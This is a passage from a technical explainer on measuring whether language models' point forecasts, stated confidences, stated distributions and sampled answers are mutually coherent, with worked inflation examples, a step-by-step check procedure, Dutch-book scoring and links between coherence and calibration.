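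Building a probe takes a lot of computation before it saves any. The artificial training set had about 66,000 series, which at 100 samples each means 6.6 million sampled numbers, and every new model needs its own probe. Because the probe learns from the model's samples, its quantiles describe what the model is likely to write, which may be a poor predictor of what will happen.

### Wording, scales and round numbers

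Models rarely use the precision that a percentage scale allows. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. These were round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

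Rounding alone can make coherent reports look inconsistent. If a model rounds to the nearest 5%, each number can be off by 2.5 points, so two reports of the same probability can differ by up to 5 points.

Models still preferred round numbers on unusual scales such as 0 to 73. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, their replies stayed close to 100. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better than the usual one for every model. Dai and Wang measured how well confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones, with 1 as the ideal. The shorter scale raised this score from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick.

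Small changes in wording matter less than changes in format. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models ten versions of the same instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". On two sets of questions, stated confidence typically varied by only one or two points between versions.

This stability is less reassuring because stated confidence also changed little when the answer changed. Xia and colleagues compared confidence in answers with different meanings, after allowing for differences between answers with the same meaning. Stated confidence differed by only 3 to 7 points, while a measure based on token probabilities differed by 17 to 20. This may help explain why models' confidence in rival answers can total well over 100%.

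Some changes in wording should affect the reply. Jhang introduced the extra fact either as something the model had learned or with "Someone said that". With the second wording, gpt-6.1-sol's probabilities moved about 5 points less, which is reasonable because hearsay is weaker evidence. Before blaming a mismatch on incoherence, a researcher has to check that the requests are for the same thing.

Asking for words instead of numbers adds another source of error. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn expressions of probability into numbers. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave most of them higher numbers. "Possible" averaged about 51%, compared with 37% for people. In early trials, some models read the scale backward, so the researchers rewrote the prompt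 to specify that higher numbers mean more likely.

Replies also vary even when the request is identical. When Jhang repeated requests for a single probability, the two replies differed by an average of 2.3 points for gpt-6.1-sol and by 8 to 10 points for two small models. A gap of 8 points between two reports would therefore be notable for gpt-6.1-sol but ordinary for the small models.

### Which distribution is the model's belief?

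A perfectly coherent model's sampled distribution can differ from its stated distribution. Treating the sampled distribution as the model's actual beliefs, and the stated distribution as its attempt to report them, can therefore be a mistake. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to option A being right and 40% to option B. If it is scored only on accuracy, it should choose A every time. Its sampled distribution should then be 100% A, while its stated distribution should be 60% A.

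The same is true of inflation in 2027. A model that always reports its median might answer 2.4% in each of 100 conversations, while stating a distribution that runs from 0% to 5%. The samples show how much its best prediction varies, not how uncertain it is about inflation. They can show that uncertainty only if the model answers with random draws from the outcomes it considers possible. A researcher could ask for such draws directly, but would then have to check that the model can produce them.

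Token probabilities raise the same difficulty, because they also describe what the model will write next. They can still be useful evidence about the world, as the better FermiEval ranges show, but they aren't always better than written distributions. Jhang cites work by Meister and colleagues on predicting the distribution of opinions in a population, where models' written distributions were closer to the real ones than their token probabilities were.

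The stated distribution is the closest equivalent to a human forecaster's histogram, and it is also what a user sees, but it can change from one conversation to the next. Epstein and colleagues argue that a model's belief should stay the same between runs, since otherwise the model could defend any narrow range as what it believed at that moment. They say that if the distribution does vary, the model should report the average. A model that is certain of inflation between 2% and 3% in half of its conversations, and between 3% and 4% in the other half, would then give each range 50%.

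The choice of method determines what a mismatch means. If a point answer conflicts with the stated distribution, the model's reports are inconsistent, whatever it believes. If stated confidence conflicts with the sampled distribution, the model may be describing its own behavior badly, or it may be consistently choosing the most probable answer. If the stated distribution conflicts with token probabilities or a probe, the model's text leaves out or changes information that was available when it wrote the answer. This last result is the most interesting for questions about honesty but the hardest to obtain, because it requires data that most companies don't release.

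## Running the check on a model, step by step

The procedure below combines parts of published work on human forecasters and language models. It has seven steps:

1. Choose numerical questions on which the model's uncertainty is probably skewed.
2. Ask for a point answer, a stated confidence and a stated distribution, each in a new conversation.
3. Ask for the point answer in two ways, one that names the summary wanted and one that leaves it open.
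4. Repeat every request many times.
5. Work out where the mean, median and mode of the stated distribution could lie, and compare the point answer with them.
6. Estimate how much of any mismatch comes from random variation, rounding or wide bins.
7. Combine the results from all the questions.

### Choosing the questions

Skewed quantities are best because their mean, median and mode differ, so the check can show which one the model's answer matches. Construction costs, epidemic deaths and sales of a new product are good candidates because they can't fall below zero but can be several times higher than expected.

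The questions should also vary in how uncertain their answers are. For example, they could ask about the same quantity one year and five years ahead. A high number should be good news in some questions and bad news in others. Otherwise, a model that tends to give low numbers could appear optimistic or pessimistic.

It is safer to ask about future quantities than past ones, because a model may remember a past figure for its point answer but ignore it when filling in a histogram. Every request should contain the same background information, and web search should be off so that the model doesn't find different news in separate conversations. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, included the European Central Bank's latest press release and current economic figures in every prompt. Even with the same information, a model may reason differently each time. *Logically Consistent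 Accurate Forecasts* (2026) notes that two related forecasts from a model will generally reflect different and possibly competing perspectives.

### Writing the requests

For inflation in 2027, the four requests could be:

| Report | Request |
|---|---|
| Point answer, summary left open | What is your best forecast of inflation in 2027? Reply with one number. |
| Point answer, summary named | Give the number that inflation in 2027 is equally likely to be above or below. Reply with one number. |
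| Stated confidence | What is the probability that inflation in 2027 will be below 3%? |
| Stated distribution | Give the probability that inflation in 2027 will fall in each of these ranges. |

The first request resembles one that Alam and colleagues sent to ChatGPT every hour for more than a year, asking for its "best forecast" and a single estimate for each month. The instruction to reply with one number matters because, according to *QuantSightBench*, models such as GPT-5.1 often give a range without being asked for one when they forecast a quantity like Montreal's population in 2027.

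The second request describes the median in plain words. Comparing the replies to the first two requests helps explain a mismatch. If the model's median fits its distribution but its "best forecast" doesn't, the model probably takes "best" to mean something other than the median. If neither fits, the vagueness of "best" can't be the whole explanation. A researcher could add requests for the mean and the mode, but a wrong mean might only show that the model is bad at calculating means.

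The third request is about a fixed event, inflation below 3%. Asking how confident the model is in its point answer would require showing it that answer, and models tend to give higher confidence to answers presented as their own. The threshold should also be the edge of a bin. With a threshold of 2.5% and bins one point wide, the histogram would give only a range of probabilities to compare with the reply.

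The bins need exact edges. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) points out that the range "3.5 to 3.9" in the Philadelphia survey runs up to 4.0, because forecasters report one decimal place. A model might not read it that way, so "at least 3.5% and below 4%" is better. An open-ended bin, such as "6% or more", leaves the mean without an upper limit. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* assumes such bins are as wide as the others, which is convenient but may be wrong for a very skewed quantity. Asking the model for the highest value it considers possible avoids the assumption.

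Changing the bins can also change the reply. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (2024) analyzes an experiment in which people reported different distributions for inflation after researchers moved the bins up or down or changed their width. Using one set of bins in half of the runs and another in the rest would show whether a mismatch depends on the bins.

Asking for the parameters of a curve would avoid bins, but a model that entered a parameter on the wrong scale would look wildly incoherent. In *OpenEstimate* (2025), models choose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and give its parameters. The parameters of a lognormal distribution are on a logarithmic scale, so the prompt includes a warning that a model that enters 30 when it means $30 has stated a median of about $10 trillion.

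### Separate conversations or a single one

The main version of the check uses a new conversation for every request, with any memory feature turned off, so that the model can't use earlier replies to make later ones consistent. For example, if the model could see a histogram it had just written, it could add up the first three bins and give the total as its confidence.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave three models 30 groups of related questions about future events. Each group tested one of three rules of probability. One rule implies, for example, that a film is at least as likely to score 90% or higher on a review site as it is to score 95% or higher. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the models broke the rules more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in one conversation,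 Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of groups and Gemma 4 31B broke them in one group.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but don't carry one consistent set of beliefs across conversations. Running the check in separate conversations therefore tests whether a user who asks only for a forecast and another who asks only for probabilities would get compatible replies, while running it in a single conversation tests whether the model can reconcile the two when both appear together.

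Comparing separate and joint conversations also shows which report the model adjusts. Suppose that in separate conversations a model predicts 1.8% and states a distribution with a median of 2.9%. If the median drops to 2.0% when the model gives its prediction first in a joint conversation, the model has fitted its distribution to its prediction. The distribution should come first in half of the joint conversations, because the model may adjust whichever report comes second.

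### A worked example

Suppose a model gives these probabilities for inflation:

| Inflation | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% to 2% | 15% | 20% |
| 2% to 3% | 35% | 55% |
| 3% to 4% | 20% | 75% |
| 4% to 5% | 15% | 90% |
| 5% to 6% | 10% | 100% |

The lowest possible mean comes from putting all the probability at the bottom of each bin, as Engelberg, Manski and Williams did for human forecasters:

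The mean of the stated distribution is 0.05 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.10 × 5 = 2.55%.

Moving the probability from the bottom of each bin to the top raises the mean by one percentage point, so the mean lies between 2.55% and 3.55%. The running total passes 50% in the bin from 2% to 3%, so the median is there. That bin also has the most probability, so the mode is usually assumed to be there too.

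A point answer of 2.2% could be the median or the mode, but not the mean. An answer of 1.8% could not be any of the three. By the quantile formula, it would be the best answer only if over-predicting inflation by a point were at least 4 times as bad as under-predicting it by the same amount. An answer of 2.8% could be any of the three, so it passes the check, but the check does not show which one the model reported. Narrower bins would make such overlaps less common.

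Suppose the model also says that inflation has an 80% chance of staying below 3%. The first three bins cover that same range but add up to 55%, so the two answers contradict each other. This contradiction doesn't depend on how the model chose its point answer, or on where the probability lies within each bin.

### The statistics

Five statistics summarize the results across many questions.

| Statistic | Calculation | In the example |
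|---|---|---|
| Share outside all bounds | Share of point answers that can't be the mean, median or mode, or lie between them | 2.2% is inside and 1.8% is outside |
| Direction of the misses | Share of the outside answers that are too low | 1.8% is too low |
| Percentile | Probability that the distribution puts below the point answer | 27th for 2.2%, 17th for 1.8% |
| Correlation with spread | Correlation between the percentile and the width of the distribution | Requires many questions |
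| Confidence gap | Stated confidence minus the total of the matching bins | 80% − 55% = 25 points |

To calculate the percentiles in the table, we assume that the probability is spread evenly within each bin. An answer of 2.2% is a fifth of the way through the third bin, so its percentile is 20 + 0.2 × 35 = 27. Without that assumption, we know only that the answer lies between the 20th and 55th percentiles.

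The average percentile can be close to the middle even when many answers are outside the bounds. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) found this when it compared models' forecasts of company earnings with human analysts' forecasts, rather than with the models' own distributions. Only 41% of the models' forecasts were within the analysts' range, with 35% below it and 24% above. But the high and low misses mostly canceled out, so their average percentile among the analysts' forecasts was about the 43rd.

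The fourth statistic helps to identify the cause of a tilt. The width of a distribution can be measured by its interquartile range, which in the example runs from about 2.1% to 4.0%. For distributions of roughly the same shape, there are three simple possibilities:

- If the model always reports the same quantile, as it should when costs rise in proportion to the error on each side, the percentile won't change with the width.
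- If the model always subtracts a fixed amount, such as 0.3 points, the percentile will be closer to the middle when the distribution is wide.
- If the model subtracts more than in proportion to the width, as linex loss implies, the percentile will be further from the middle when the distribution is wide.

To compare quantities with different units, such as inflation and epidemic deaths, a researcher can first divide each interquartile range by the median.

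### Random variation

A model's replies to identical requests vary, so even a coherent model will sometimes fail the check. The simplest way to estimate how often is to test the median of one run's histogram against the bounds from another run's. Both histograms come from the same request, so any failure comes from random variation. If 6% of these comparisons fail but 20% of the point answers do, random variation alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

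Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, give a formula for the *noise floor*, the average error that a coherent model with the same random variation would show. The formula also works for the confidence gap. They asked Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, both whether a label applied and whether it did not apply. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. Li and colleagues asked every question twice and divided the difference between the two totals by √2, because the difference between two noisy totals has √2 times the standard deviation of one total. The noise floor is the average of these figures. Jev's totals were off by 6.4 points on average, about five times its noise floor.

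In the inflation example, the confidence gap might be 25 points in the first run and 21 in the second. The noise estimate for that question is 4/√2, or about 3 points, far less than the gap.

An average can hide large differences between repeats. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, sent each of 1,000 requests to Jev twice and found an average difference of 1.9 points. They had set a tolerance of 2 points, but about a quarter of the pairs exceeded it. Anyone who sets a tolerance should therefore look at the whole range of differences.

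Repeating a question in the same words may also understate the variation in a model's answers, because the model might respond consistently to one phrasing. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models and asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". He asked for a probability directly, and also for the probabilities needed to calculate it. His method divides the difference between the two results into noise and a persistent part.

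The same method works for the gap between a point answer and the median of the distribution. The gaps in this table, in percentage points, are invented:

| Question | First wording | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| B | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

With the first wording alone, the two questions look equally bad. The other wordings show that the gap on question A is noise, while the gap on question B is persistent. To summarize many questions, Potash calculates the variance across wordings for each question and averages the results. Here the variances are 0.39 and 0.01, so the average is 0.20. He then averages the squares of the figures in the last column, which gives 0.245, and subtracts a third of the noise variance, because averaging three replies leaves a third of it. The square root of the result is the persistent gap:

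√(0.245 − 0.20/3) ≈ 0.42 points.

In Potash's results, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average mismatch, equivalent to about 6.5 points for probabilities near 50%, and their replies varied by similar amounts. But GLM's persistent mismatch was less than half as large as Gemini's, and too small to distinguish from zero. Averaging several replies from each model would therefore remove most of GLM's mismatch but leave most of Gemini's.

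### Rounding and coarse bins

Because models tend to give round numbers, a researcher should check whether rounding could explain a particular mismatch. If the model in the inflation example rounded every probability to the nearest 5%, each could be off by up to 2.5 points. The lowest possible mean would fall from 2.55% to about 2.33% if the unrounded probabilities were 2.5 points higher in each of the bottom three bins and 2.5 points lower in each of the top three. Rounding could therefore explain a point answer of 2.4%, but not one of 2.2%.

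The same shift would raise the probability of inflation below 3% from 55% to 62.5%. If the stated 80% was also really 77.5%, the confidence gap would shrink from 25 points to 15, so rounding can't remove the contradiction.

Coarse bins usually hide mismatches by widening the bounds, but they can create a mismatch for the mode, because the bin with the most probability doesn't always contain the peak of the distribution. If an answer fails only the test for the mode, repeating the request with narrower bins would show whether the coarse bins caused the failure.

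### How many repetitions

The number of repetitions needed depends on the model and the type of request. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play chief financial officers and rate their optimism about the economy from 0 to 100, making each of 6,075 requests three times. About 96% of the variance was between requests and 4% between repeats of the same request, which implies that a typical rating was about 3 points from the average for its request. A few repeats are enough when point answers are this stable.

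Distributions can take more repetitions. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probabilities that a traveler would fly to each of 300 American airports. For flights from Indianapolis, Llama 3.3 70B needed 3 replies to name nearly all the destinations it would ever name, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed 17. The study used a low temperature, which reduces variation, so 20 repetitions is a reasonable minimum for a histogram.

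With 100 questions, four requests per question and 20 repetitions of each request, the check takes 8,000 replies. Most research groups can afford this. Potash paid between $1 and $70 per model for 1,600 to 1,900 short replies.

### Combining the results

With 20 point answers and 20 histograms for each question, a researcher can compare every answer with every histogram and record the share of the 400 pairs that fail. Averaging the histograms first is simpler, but it can make disagreement between conversations look like ordinary uncertainty.

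The median is a safer summary of repeated point answers than the mean. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) warns that a model generating numbers as text has a tiny chance of writing an enormous one, which can badly skew the mean.

Some replies won't be usable. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) discards invalid replies and rescales distributions that don't add up to 100%. A coherence study should report how often it does either, because a total of 120% is itself incoherent.

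Each question should count equally in the final figures, and the margin of error should be based on the number of questions, because 20 replies to one question aren't 20 independent tests. If 15 of 100 questions fail, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. If 12 of those 15 answers are too low and 3 are too high, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 4% of the time.

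Comparisons between models should also account for how confident each model is. Probabilities close to 0% or 100% leave little room for small inconsistencies to show, so a model that gives them can look more coherent than a cautious one. To address this, Li and colleagues also compared models on only the questions where the models gave similar probabilities.

### Multiple-choice questions

For a question with fixed options, the evaluator asks the model in separate requests for the best option, the probability that a particular option is right, and the probability of every option. All the requests must list the same options, in randomly varied order. If the distribution includes "None of the above", as in Wang and colleagues' prompts, the other requests should include it too.

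Suppose a model chooses B and gives it a 70% chance of being right, but its stated distribution is 45% for A, 35% for B and 20% for C. The model didn't choose its most probable option, and its confidence in B is 35 percentage points higher than the probability in its distribution.

The difference in probability between the top option and the chosen one is a better measure than a count of how often the model fails to choose its top option, because a count would treat a near tie as a serious fault. The difference is 10 points here, but it would be only 2 if A had 41% and B had 39%.

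The confidence gap can also be measured for groups of options. Chen and Li described small invented populations to four systems and got each system's probability for an event, such as an object belonging to one of two categories. They also got its probability for every category and added together those for the categories in the event. For Jev, the two figures differed by 18 points on average, about nine times the difference between its replies to identical requests. For three small open models, Chen and Li took the probabilities from the models' outputs instead of asking for them in words, and the figures differed by 25 to 36 points. These models gave the same result every time, so random variation did not contribute to the gap.

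Individual gaps can be much larger. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) describes two systems that classified a question using 50 narrow categories. One system's probabilities for the numeric categories added up to 83%, but it gave 71% when asked about the numeric group as a whole. The other system's figures were 0.3% and 97%.

### Direct evidence on numerical questions

The closest numerical comparison is in *AutoElicit* (2024), which used GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. The model stated distributions for the parameters of formulas that predict outcomes such as urinary tract infections. Each parameter shows how much one factor matters. The researchers also had the model make the predictions itself, and worked out which parameters would reproduce them. The two sets of parameters differed, and those implied by the predictions were often centered on zero, which would mean that the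 factor had no effect. The researchers suspected that the model had useful knowledge but couldn't apply it when making predictions, which would make its stated distributions the better guide.

Epstein and colleagues designed FermiEval to collect both point estimates and ranges, but scored the ranges against the correct answers. One could use the same kind of data to check how often a model's estimates fall outside its own ranges, and whether the estimates always sit toward one end of them.

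The check needs both predictions and probabilities, but economists who simulate forecaster surveys have mostly collected only predictions. Hansen and colleagues analyzed only predictions in their simulation of the Philadelphia survey. The European Central Bank's survey, like the Philadelphia survey, collects both, but Iadisernia and Camassa prompted GPT-4o only for predictions.

Iadisernia and Camassa's results also show why prompting a model with different personas can't replace asking it for a distribution. They gave GPT-4o 2,368 descriptions of economic experts, but its forecasts of the next year's inflation typically had a standard deviation of only 0.04 points, compared with 0.24 for the human panel. Such close agreement is little evidence of how much uncertainty the model would state if asked.

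In *HouseholdBench* (2026), models fill in ten-range inflation histograms to predict what a particular household told a survey. A mismatch between such a histogram and the model's own forecast would show only that the model disagrees with the household.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a format close to this check's in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* Four models with web search estimated 16 economic indicators every hour, and the researchers simulated a $1 bet on the prediction-market range that contained the latest estimate. The market's ranges already divided the possible outcomes into bins, but the researchers didn't ask the models for the probability of each bin.

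## Scoring contradictions among stated probabilities, and training against them

If a model puts the chance of inflation below 3% at 80% in one conversation and 55% in another, its answers contradict each other by 25 percentage points. Dozens of related answers have too many possible contradictions to check one at a time. A theorem Bruno de Finetti published in 1937 makes it possible to combine them into one score, which researchers have used to compare and train models.

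### Turning probabilities into prices

We can treat each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. If a model gives an event a 30% chance, a bettor can buy or sell its ticket for $0.30. A *Dutch book* is a set of these bets that earns the bettor a profit whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against it.

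One half of the proof is short. If all the prices come from a single distribution, each ticket's price equals its average payout under that distribution. Any combination of bets then breaks even on average, so it can't make a profit in every outcome.

The other half is geometric. Each possible outcome gives a list of ones and zeros showing what every ticket would pay. The coherent price lists are the weighted averages of these lists, and together they form a solid shape with flat sides. If a price list lies outside the shape, a flat surface can separate it from the shape, and the tilt of that surface shows how many of each ticket to buy or sell for a guaranteed profit.

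Andrews and Sarkar score a set of probabilities by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked, where one ticket bought or sold counts as one unit. A linear program, a standard method for finding the best choice within fixed limits, finds the bets. It chooses the amount b of each ticket, with sales counting as negative, to make the worst-case value of

total of b × (payoff − price) over all tickets

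as high as possible, while the sizes of the bets add up to no more than one unit.

In the inflation example, these bets exploit the contradiction between the histogram and the 80% claim:

| Bet | Money now | If inflation is below 3% | If it is 3% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy one ticket on each of the three lower bins | −$0.55 | +$1 | $0 |
| Sell one ticket on "below 3%" | +$0.80 | −$1 | $0 |
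| Total | +$0.25 | $0 | $0 |

The bettor keeps $0.25 in either case. The bets involve four tickets, so the score is 0.25/4 = 0.0625.

The score is also the smallest correction that would make the probabilities coherent. If the model lowered its 80% to 73.75%, raised each of the three lower bins by 6.25 points, and lowered each upper bin by the same amount, the lower bins would also add up to 73.75%. Every coherent set of probabilities differs from the original by at least 6.25 points for at least one probability.

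Scores are comparable only when they come from the same set of questions. If the model had stated the 55% as a single number, the bettor would need only two tickets, and the same contradiction would score 0.125. Adding questions can raise the score but never lower it. When two groups of questions have no logical connection, their joint score is the higher of the two, so a model with one large contradiction can score worse than a model with many small ones.

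Asking a model for its median turns a point answer into a probability that someone can bet on. If the model says that inflation is equally likely to be above or below 1.8%, it has given "below 1.8%" a probability of 50%. Its histogram gives only 20% to everything below 2%. A bettor can sell the model a $1 ticket on "below 1.8%" for $0.50, buy $1 tickets on the two lowest bins for $0.20 in total, and keep at least $0.30 whatever inflation turns out to be. Over the three tickets, that is $0.10 per $1 staked. A reply of 1.8% to a request for a "best forecast" doesn't allow this bet, because the model hasn't said whether it is reporting the median, the mean or some other summary of its distribution.

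### Fifteen models forecasting stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar showed models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four bins and asked about all 14 events that the bins can form, such as "in the lowest bin" and "not in the lowest bin". They asked each question in a separate session. The study covered 15 models and 100 stock-days (one stock on one date), with 365,100 requests across all its experiments.

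The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average score of 0.002. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average of 0.199, so on a typical stock-day at least one of its 14 probabilities would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. Rounding can't explain even the lowest score, because the models gave four decimal places and rounding at that precision could produce a score of at most 0.00005.

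Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Coherence scores clearly separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while Brier scores separated 32. The two rankings nevertheless agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

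That correlation may be unusually high because next-day stock returns are very hard to predict. Extra knowledge gives a forecaster little advantage, so erratic probabilities may account for much of the difference in accuracy. Some models' training data may also cover the dates in the sample, which would improve their Brier scores. Coherence could be a weaker guide to accuracy on questions where some models know far more than others.

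Little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence was random. The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, and averaging the repetitions reduced incoherence only slightly. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of the notes increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the person guessed a probability of about 70%. A note that pulls every answer toward 70% would have this effect, because an event and its opposite can't both be 70% likely.

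Relevant information could also make the model less coherent. Adding a recent news headline about the company greatly increased the incoherence score, as did telling the model to count how many past returns fell in each bin and start from those proportions. Giving the model the finished counts lowered the score.

Grouping the questions made the model more coherent, whereas most of the notes made it less so. Putting an event and its opposite in the same request reduced the incoherence, and putting all 14 events together nearly eliminated it. This matches what Filbry and colleagues found when they put related questions in one conversation.

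Answers were less coherent when the questions had more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions about two stocks. In some sets, four of the questions split one event into all its possible combinations with the other stock's return, so the answers had to obey an extra rule. Those sets scored about 0.001 higher (less coherent) than sets of the same size without that rule. When the questions covered one stock's returns on two days instead, the difference was about 0.002.

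### Lower confidence on easier questions

On CoherenceBench, a set of tests by Matta, Naphade and Zou, one model gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this result applies to one way of measuring the model's confidence.

The test uses questions that require two facts, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" The easier version supplies the first fact by asking for the capital of France. Anyone who is sure of the answer to the harder question should be at least as sure of the answer to the easier one.

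The researchers tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They measured confidence by asking the model to state it, by reading the token probability of "true" when it judged its own answer, and by sampling 16 answers and counting how many agreed. The 31% figure comes from sampling. Stated confidence was lower on the easier question only 4.9% of the time, but mainly because it was close to 100% on both questions.

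Another test added up the model's stated confidence in the different answers it had given to the same question. The total should be 100%, but on average it was off by more than 500 percentage points. A model that is nearly certain of every answer fails this test, even though it can pass tests that compare one question with another.

A violation in the sampled answers may mean that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the answers don't reflect its beliefs. Matta and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

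Their summary also separates coherence from calibration more sharply than their results do. They write that widely used measures appear well calibrated, but on the same model, the calibration error was 0.25 for sampling and at least 0.70 for the other two methods. They also write that common ways of reducing calibration error leave violations unchanged. But when Llama-3-8B reasoned step by step, its calibration error fell by 22%, and so did one measure of incoherence, by 41%. That measure compares confidence in a two-part question with confidence in its parts. The model's sensitivity to rewording hardly changed.

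### What contradictions prove about calibration

In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) works out how much can be proved about a model's calibration from a set of contradictions, without knowing the correct answers. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, its average probability for each event equals how often that event happens. Real frequencies are always coherent, so the averages must be too, even if individual answers aren't.

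In the earlier tennis example, the chances the model gave the two players added up to 100% on average over the ten matches, so it could contradict itself about every match and still be perfectly calibrated.

If a model's average stated probabilities contradict each other, the model must be miscalibrated, and we can tell this without knowing which answers are correct. In the earlier study of four-option questions, models' confidence in the options totaled between about 135% and 315% on average. Only one option in four is correct, so the average confidence should be 25%. A total of 135% means an average of 34%, or 9 points too high, and a total of 315% means an average of 79%, or 54 points too high.

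The same reasoning applies to the confidence gap in the inflation check. If stated confidence exceeds the total of the matching bins by 25 points on average over many questions, they can't both be calibrated. Their average errors must add up to at least 25 points, but the gap doesn't show how much each contributes.

Kato warns against treating the size of the incoherence as the size of the miscalibration. In one of his examples, answers are 3/16 away from coherence on average, but the provable calibration error is only 1/16. A result of zero means only that the test has not found a problem. In Kato's experiments on systems that return probabilities for classification questions, all seven main tests proved some miscalibration, with minimum errors from 0.03 to 0.19.

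### When coherence goes with accuracy

For any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is more accurate, as measured by total Brier score, in every possible outcome. Predd and colleagues proved this in 2009, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends the result to corrections that enforce only some of the rules of probability.

The correction replaces the stated probabilities with the nearest coherent set, measuring distance by the sum of squared changes. In the inflation example, this lowers the 80% claim to 70%, raises each lower bin by 5 points and lowers each upper bin by 5 points. The total squared error over the seven probabilities falls by 0.025, whatever inflation turns out to be. If inflation is between 3% and 4%, for example, the total falls from 1.460 to 1.435.

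The improvement is guaranteed but small. It also applies only to the total, so individual probabilities can get worse. If inflation does stay below 3%, the original 80% was better than the corrected 70%.

Whether more coherent forecasters are also more accurate is a separate question. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with ten logical rules and models that are now old, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. Their score is also a guaranteed betting profit, but it penalizes contradictions more heavily when probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, it is

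−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Probabilities of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and score 0.010, while 89% and 1% add up to 90% and score 0.057. Both totals are off by 10 points, and Andrews and Sarkar's method would give both pairs 0.05. The difference matters for rare events, because moving from 1% to 11% is a much bigger change in belief than moving from 50% to 60%.

The table shows the correlation between forecasters' inconsistency and their Brier scores for several rules. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

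| Rule | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite total 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A happens) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The simplest rule was a poor guide on the news questions, while the rule about conditional probabilities worked well on both sets. This may be because a model can pass the simplest rule by answering 50% to everything, but doing so breaks the conditional rule, which would require a 25% probability that both events occur.

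Paleka and colleagues point out that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. To test whether consistency itself improves accuracy, they built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. The adjusted answers were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. This doesn't conflict with the guaranteed improvement, which covers all the related answers together, because Paleka and colleagues scored only the original question.

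Newer models may need subtler tests. According to *The best forecasters agree with themselves* by FutureSearch, which builds and tests forecasting agents, leading agents rarely break simple logical rules. But an agent might, for example, assign an 8% chance to Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance to it invading Austria. These numbers allow no Dutch book, but they imply an implausible 87.5% chance that Russia invades Austria if it invades any such country.

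FutureSearch had a model look for such oddities in nine agents' forecasts and correct them, then measured how far the probabilities moved. The agents whose probabilities moved least were usually the most accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85 over 1,430 questions. The corrections improved all nine agents' Brier scores, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, though only four improvements were statistically significant. The size of the corrections measures more than coherence, because the reviewing model uses its knowledge of the world to decide what is plausible. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect the reviewer's judgment of accuracy.

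### Rescaling confidence in rival answers

Contradictions can also help correct a model's confidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* gives the example of a model that doesn't know when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born. Asked about each year separately, it might give 60% to 1980 and 60% to 1990. If those were the only candidates, dividing each by their total of 120% would lower it to 50%.

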